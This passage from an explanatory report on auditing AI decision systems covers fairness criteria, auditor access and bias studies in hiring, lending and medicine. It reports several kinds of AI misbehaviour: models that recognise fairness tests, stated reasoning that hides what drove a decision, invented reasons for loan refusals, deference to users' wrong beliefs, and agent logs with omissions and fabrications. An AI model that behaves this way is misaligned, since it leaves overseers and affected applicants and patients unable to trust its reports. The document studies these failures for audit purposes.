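An audit result applies to one version of a system, used on one population for one purpose, and any of these can change. In the previous section's example, the system erred on 30% of complicated claims and 5% of simple ones, and one claim in five was complicated, which gave an error rate of 10%. If the share of complicated claims doubles, the error rate rises to 15%, even if the model stays the same. The purpose can also change without any change to the model. Suppose the agency audits Dana's risk score as a way of choosing claims for review and later starts refusing claims because of it. A false alarm that would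 previously have led to an interview now makes the claimant lose her benefit.

For this reason, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that audits should continue for as long as a system is in use, even though the right answers may arrive late or never. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends comparing each updated model with a frozen copy of the old version and reporting each group's error rates under both. Running both versions on the same cases lets the auditor separate the effect of the update from the effect of a changing population.

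Every test has some chance of a false alarm, so repeated testing makes at least one more likely. If the agency runs a separate test each month at the 5% level, an acceptable system has a 46% chance of failing at least once within a year. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary test as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

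### Anytime-valid auditing

An *anytime-valid* test limits the risk of a false alarm no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when they stop. Zhou and colleagues build such tests by treating an audit as a series of bets.

Suppose the agency requires the system to be right at least 90% of the time. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the system does worse. If the bet is designed for a system that is right 80% of the time, each wrong output multiplies the money by 0.20/0.10, or 2, and each right output multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or 8/9. For a system that is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The auditor can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm at €20, with a false alarm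 risk of at most 5%. Reaching €20 takes roughly 25 cases on average if the system is wrong 30% of the time, and roughly 70 if it is wrong 20% of the time.

A single running bet reacts slowly if the system gets worse later. After 100 correct outputs in a row, the €1 has shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent, and the auditor would need a long series of errors to win it back. Some of the tests Zhou and colleagues propose avoid this by splitting the money among bets that start at different times.

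*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) makes a related distinction between continuous fairness monitors that are reliable at each single moment and those that are reliable over the whole period at once. An agency that plans to suspend its system at the first alarm needs the second kind.

The betting method also lets the auditor choose the next case based on earlier results, which helps find weak spots. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that had no access to the categories learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

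Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. A failure shows, within the stated false alarm risk, that the system performs badly on some sizeable group of cases, while a pass shows only that this auditor did not find such a group. In simulations with a known weak spot, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies good performance on every sizeable group only if the auditor's search would eventually find any weak group, and only as the number of cases grows without limit. They also prove that an auditor can't usefully declare a pass before checking the agreed number of cases, because the search might still find a weak group.

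### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with unlimited data, an auditor has to decide what counts as fair. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS, the risk score from the *Loomis* case, had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that the disparity ProPublica found follows from this equal accuracy when the groups reoffend at different rates.

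The argument uses four quantities:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *Precision*, v, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The *miss rate*, m, is the share of reoffenders whom the system rates low risk.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the system rates high risk.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the system correctly flags Np(1 − m) of them. A precision of v means that there are (1 − v)/v false flags for every correct one, so the number of false flags is Np(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

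false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. The table applies the identity to two groups, each with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
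| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk. The provider could lower A's false positive rate to 4.4% without changing the system's precision for A, but the system would then miss 82.5% of A's reoffenders.

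Chouldechova used the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Chouldechova cites a parallel proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, which covers average scores instead of high-risk and low-risk labels.

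Mathematics alone can't determine which criterion to use. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. One approach is to choose by the harm each kind of error does. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Roy and colleagues would compare groups by missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. A delay in treatment can kill, while a false alarm mainly leads to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. At sentencing, a false positive can mean a longer sentence for someone who would not have reoffended, so the case for comparing false positive rates is stronger there.

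The choice also depends on what the auditor can measure. Selection rates, the share of each group that gets a job or a loan, are easier to audit than errors because comparing them requires no knowledge of later outcomes. New York City requires this measure for hiring tools.

The law may rule out some corrections. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited loans from a large US online platform and found that the risk estimates were miscalibrated, meaning that the same estimate corresponded to different real risks in different groups. The platform could correct this by including race and gender in its models, but that would violate fair-lending law. A system that passes a fairness audit has met one chosen criterion, and it may fail another that seems just as reasonable.

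### What different kinds of access allow

The auditor's conclusions also depend on what the provider and the deployer let them see. With *black-box access*, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot examine the model, its training data or its records. Internal access lets the auditor examine the model, the code and the training data. Decision records show what happened in real cases, including what the reviewer did.

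| Access | What an auditor could do in Dana's case | What this could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit her file with and without the two house moves | Whether moving house raises her risk score | Why it does, and how caseworkers use the score |
| Internal | Inspect the training data and the proxy target | That the model learned to predict recovered money | Whether caseworkers correct the resulting errors |
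| Decision records | Compare the original documents, the summary and the refusal | That the missing sentence led to a wrong decision | How the system treats new kinds of cases, and anything nobody recorded |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. This lets the provider keep its code secret, and lets the auditor use the same test on very different systems and try invented cases before anyone's benefit is at stake. The behaviour the auditor observes is also clearly the system's own. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

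These tests of the system alone cannot measure the catch rate or the false override rate, because both depend on the reviewer. To measure them, the auditor needs records of the AI output and the final decision, along with the right answer. Good records are often missing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

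The people with the most access to a system are often the least independent. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams have full access, regulators and trusted outside auditors usually have at least partial access, and researchers and users have only black-box access. Verma and colleagues write that outsiders do not see internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely publish the results.

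### Auditing a provider who may not be honest

A provider who can recognise audit queries can make black-box results unreliable. Researchers have proposed several remedies that give the auditor something the provider does not know or does not control.

One approach is to hide the audit cases from the provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the provider answers many more cases than the audit needs. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, lets the auditor read the answers to the real audit cases without revealing which they are. The auditor also includes some verification cases, for which they already know what the system tells ordinary users. If the provider has altered 1% of its answers, 50 verification cases that it can't recognise have a 39% chance of exposing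 this. If it has altered 5%, the chance is 92%. A dishonest provider doesn't know which cases count, so it would have to alter many more answers to influence the result, which would make it easier to catch. The auditor needs the legal power to make the provider take part.

Another remedy is for the auditor to know some of the right answers independently. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) have the auditor collect labelled cases and check whether the provider's answers fit them as well as an honest system's would. A benefits auditor might use old claims that independent doctors have re-examined. The auditor must keep these cases private, because the paper proves that a provider who knows everything the auditor knows can always appear both fair and honest. The labels must also be reliable, or the auditor may accuse an honest provider.

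### Complete records and claims about AI agents

The third remedy is complete records. They are especially important for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or changing database entries. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. But Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

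Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim auditable, the firm has to specify four things in advance:

- **The policy, including its version.** Here, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email.
- **The actions and period.** The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March.
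- **The records and who writes them.** The agent keeps its own log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.
- **The decision rule.** The auditor must reach one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.

In the case Zhao and colleagues constructed, the gateway shows that one email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the approval server's log has no approval for the email. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The auditor has to call that email undecidable, because an approval may have existed.

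Supporting the claim is much harder than contradicting it. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows three properly approved emails. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and not logged it, so it can't support the claim. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect the entries in the log but can't reveal an email that was never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A cryptographic check of that log found none of them, while comparison with a log kept outside the software found all 28.

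Dana's agency could similarly claim that a caseworker reads the medical evidence before every refusal. An auditor could compare the payment system's list of March refusals with the document server's log of who opened which file. If the log is complete, one refusal with an unopened file would contradict the claim. Before the log could support the claim, the agency would have to change "reads" to "opens", because the server can't record whether the caseworker noticed the sentence about the cup.

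## Tests of AI systems on their own: which errors they bring to decisions

Researchers can test an AI system without a human reviewer to find out which cases it gets wrong and why, which its error rate does not show. This works because they choose the inputs and can compare each output with a known answer or with the output for a nearly identical case.

### A proxy target that understated Black patients' needs

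The best-known error from a proxy target came from a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' health records at a large academic hospital.

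Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore ranked them too low for how sick they were. Removing the gap in health at the cut-off would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors were not prompted to consider patients below the top 45%, so the error could keep patients from being enrolled without anyone reviewing their cases.

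Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the developer on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This change removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. The hospital's data had been good enough, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the wrong target.

### A sepsis model that performed differently in each hospital

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that it would score a random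 patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Across several outside validations, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One suspected cause was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. By the time a doctor orders antibiotics, she usually suspects an infection already, so an alert adds little. Another was that the model was trained to predict a proxy for sepsis that did not follow a clinical definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also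 retrain this version on their own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. It did better than the first version in all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

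| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share flagged if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. If those patients count as missed, the model flagged only 42% of cases in Michigan. The thresholds don't transfer between the two sites either. Michigan would catch fewer cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

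In Michigan, staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. When the model misses a case, staff have to notice it without an alert. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

These figures may overstate the model's accuracy. A case counts as sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis does not count as a miss. An alert that prompts such an order can also help create the case it seems to have predicted. Sepsis rates did not change significantly when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this second effect was small.

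### Unequal treatment in hiring and lending

Researchers test for unequal treatment by submitting applications that are identical except for a detail that signals race or gender, such as the name. Social scientists have long used this method on human employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to eight language models, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. Other studies from the same period found the opposite.

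Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants with Black and White names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White names more often by 2.12 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. A gap in either direction means that some people lose an interview because of their name.

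The newest models may show no demographic gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a position in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any demographic one. The study was large enough to rule out a modest demographic penalty in the rankings for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

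A model can also recognise this kind of test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one profile under four names and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the answer identified a fairness or bias test. The models also judged all four candidates equal every time, so the test revealed no preference. In a disguised version, where qualifications also varied, only 2% of answers mentioned such a test, and there was still no clear demographic gap. This makes it less likely that the models looked fair only because they had recognised the test.

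Adding realistic detail to a prompt can bring back bias that instructions had removed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that models instructed to avoid bias showed almost none in a simple test. They then added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture, and Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Across models and scenarios, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female candidates. Deleting the employer's statements about diversity made little difference. Editing how the model represents race and gender internally reduced the gap to below 2.5 points, but only someone with access to the model's internals can do this.

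In lending, the signal may be an address instead of a name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly White one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three models refused applications more often with the real neighbourhood. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the White one.

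Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen2.5's from 4.1 to 4.6. These results may overstate the problem in real lending. The applications omitted credit scores and savings, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight, and lenders are more likely to use larger models.

The result also depends on which output the auditor measures. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The average estimate was higher for men in every model, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from adjectives, which were words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up where only the name, title and pronouns differed, the male estimate was higher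 in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

An employer's tool could therefore favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when setting pay. Bias in the shortlist influences which candidates the recruiter considers, while the employer may use a biased salary estimate directly as the offer. An audit of interview invitations alone would miss the bias in pay.

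### When the set-up changes the answer

Some apparent discrimination may be part of a model's general sensitivity to small changes in its input. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that retrieve and rank résumés can be about as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones.

Choices that look purely technical can also change a decision. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. One set-up, for instance, left worked examples out of the instructions, and another asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy against human coding was similar in all eight, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. When an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial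 crisis, five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, and three under social welfare. A department that counts such labels to see what Parliament cares about would get different results from each set-up.

The answers also varied between runs of the same set-up. Yorke ran the default set-up five times, and any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The default disagreed more with every other set-up, on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. However, the repeat runs took place about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model over time may explain part of the difference.

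Yorke also tested a common method of selecting outputs for human review, which is to choose those the system is least sure about. The rule flagged any label with a score below 0.99, which covered between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the set-up. The table applies Yorke's percentages to 1,000 outputs in two of the set-ups, treating the human coding as correct.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Default set-up | Reasoning before the answer |
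|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 304 | 315 |
| Outputs sent to a reviewer | 360 | 9 |
| Wrong labels among them | about 199 | about 5 |
| Wrong labels nobody reviews | about 105 | about 310 |

Even a reviewer who corrected every wrong label she received would have a catch rate of about 65% in the default set-up and less than 2% in the other. The difference may come partly from how Yorke extracted the scores, because the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. But an agency could easily make the same mistake, and it would not notice if it checked only the system's overall accuracy.

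### Shared errors

A deployer might try to find errors by running several models, or several set-ups of one model, and reviewing only the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed on 908 questions, but for 191 of these, or 21%, the agreed label differed from the human coding. Some of those differences may be mistakes by the human coders, but a check based on agreement would miss the others.

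Adding a second model from a different company protects against errors less than that model's accuracy suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If many employers screen applicants with models that make similar errors, the same qualified person may be turned down everywhere.

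Models that judge other models can share weaknesses too, as Fox and colleagues' eight judge designs shared a weakness with omissions. Judges can also disagree about what counts as an error. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 model responses produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Before reporting an error rate measured by a model, a deployer should therefore compare that model's verdicts with people's on a sample of cases.

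### Fabrication, omission and deference

The earlier tests of AI scribes and hospital summaries showed that invented and missing facts are common in medical documentation. In legal work, the best-known fabrications are citations to nonexistent cases, some of which have appeared in court orders.

A model can also invent a reason for a decision. The loan applications in Agarwal and colleagues' study contained no credit information, but a version of Llama trained for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of the refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and in 45.9% for the matched White neighbourhoods. A loan officer who copied that reason into a refusal letter would be telling the applicant to fix a problem for which there was no evidence.

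Models may also defer to what the user already believes. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had six models from 2024 or earlier interview simulated patients, whose cases came from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. Some patients believed a wrong answer and emphasised the facts that supported it, without leaving out the contrary ones. This cut accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing among four options. In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's wrong belief.

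Warning the models about biased patients helped only a little. It worked better to have one model talk to the patient and a second, built for reasoning, make the diagnosis from the transcript. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Before these fixes, the more capable models lost less accuracy to biased patients, so current models may do better than those tested. The simulated patients also held on to their beliefs more firmly than many real patients would. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis from such a consultation may mistake it for independent support for the patient's view when it only repeats that view.

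### Stated reasons that leave out what mattered

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A deployer may give this text to reviewers to check. This check works only if the text contains whatever influenced the answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on models' decisions that their stated reasoning leaves out. They changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications and gave both versions to seven models. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more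 often, but it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

The same problem occurs in hiring. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signals of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who read only one explanation would have no reason to suspect that a different name would have changed the decision.

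Young added hints, such as a user's preferred answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their choice. Across 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints about the user's preferred answer, it was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reviewer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an acknowledgement in the reasoning.

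Sometimes the reasoning steps a model writes out make little difference to its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% were necessary on the sixth, which consisted of medical exam questions.

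A model can also openly justify an error in its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how three models handled contentious source documents. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often departed from the source without saying so, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning texts were faithful. If Dana's summariser rejected her rheumatologist's letter in the way Claude rejected sources, its reasoning might look careful, but the caseworker would not know what the letter said.

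A model can refuse different groups at similar rates but give them different reasons. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Mistral refused applications from minority and White neighbourhoods at almost the same rate. The study also compared applications from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York with versions that listed a White neighbourhood instead. When Mistral refused both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases for the real neighbourhood and 7.7% for the White one. An applicant can dispute a specific reason, such as too much debt, but can hardly dispute "Other". Instructing the models to be fair made this disparity more common.

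Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reading a model's reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour even when the reasoning is incomplete. This is plausible for errors that appear in the text, such as a wrong benefit rule or an invented examination. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where the reasoning contained nothing false but omitted important parts of the decision. Someone has to change the input and run the model again to find these omissions, which an auditor can do across many cases but a caseworker with forty files cannot.

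### From errors in a test to harm in a decision

None of these figures measures how many people an error harmed. Agarwal and colleagues tested the models with no loan officer involved, and Yorke did not test what reviewers would do with the flagged labels. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors did choose some of the patients for the programme, but their choices corrected only a small part of the disparity.

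The harm also depends on what happens after the decision. A nurse may notice sepsis that Epic's model has missed. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure whether the model saves lives. An applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may get one from another lender or give up on buying a home.

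## Laboratory experiments: do reviewers catch wrong advice?

Researchers test how often people notice an AI system's errors by showing them AI advice that contains known errors and counting how many remain in their final answers. The researchers often plant the errors themselves, so they can choose how many there are and what they look like.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors. Each heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten and saw an AI recommendation for every one. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its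 recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their own skill had not declined. Half of them also classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and these first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in it.

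In the first block, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The break-even formula explains the results in the first and last blocks. The AI made one mistake in the first ten recordings, so participants who accepted every recommendation would have been wrong only 10% of the time. The actual error rate was about 19%, so participants rejected at least 9% of the right recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy was also their catch rate, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

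A single habit can produce both failures. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time unaided and, when she disagrees with the AI, adopts its answer a third of the time, whether or not it is right. Her final accuracy is then two thirds of her own accuracy plus one third of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she ends up at 80%, better than she would do alone but worse than the AI. If the AI is right 60% of the time, she ends up at 70%, and if it is always wrong, at 50%. This weighted average can't be higher than both her unaided accuracy and the AI's. To beat both, she has to adopt the AI's answer mainly when it is right, so she needs some way to tell when it is.

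Some participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation, a remedy called *cognitive forcing*. It did not help overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the high advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Someone who believes that a system is 96% accurate may take each disagreement as a sign that they are wrong.

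The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, because they may have confused people as well as warned them. A real system would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower drop in accuracy would probably be even harder to notice.

### How often people follow wrong advice

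*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the source of the best-known figures on following wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a finding looks. For each one they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

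| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening because the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and because no patient depended on the answers.

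A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included many AI errors by design, but it suggests that readers take a missing flag as reassurance.

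Across a wider range of tasks, people resist wrong advice more often. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people's first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, they kept their answer in 80% of cases. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 34%. On this evidence, people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

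The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and in almost half of these the person had made the same mistake unaided, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Allowing for this, the figures imply that people caught roughly half of the AI's errors, not 80%, and overrode roughly a fifth of its right answers. About 27% of the final answers would then be wrong, compared with 23% for the AI alone and 31% for people alone. These are rough averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice outperformed the AI.

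People are easier to mislead when several AI systems agree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, but in more than 10% when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. When one AI shared a team's own mistake, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. Showing reviewers matching outputs from two models may therefore make the models' shared errors harder to catch.

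Deployers often choose the cases a system is unsure about for human review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but produced no clear gain on those it had got wrong. Participants who saw AI outputs adopted the wrong answers more often than not.

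### Doctors with flawed ChatGPT advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had no special training in using AI. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources. Half received the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

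Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the flawed advice did not affect scores on the three cases without planted errors, it lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

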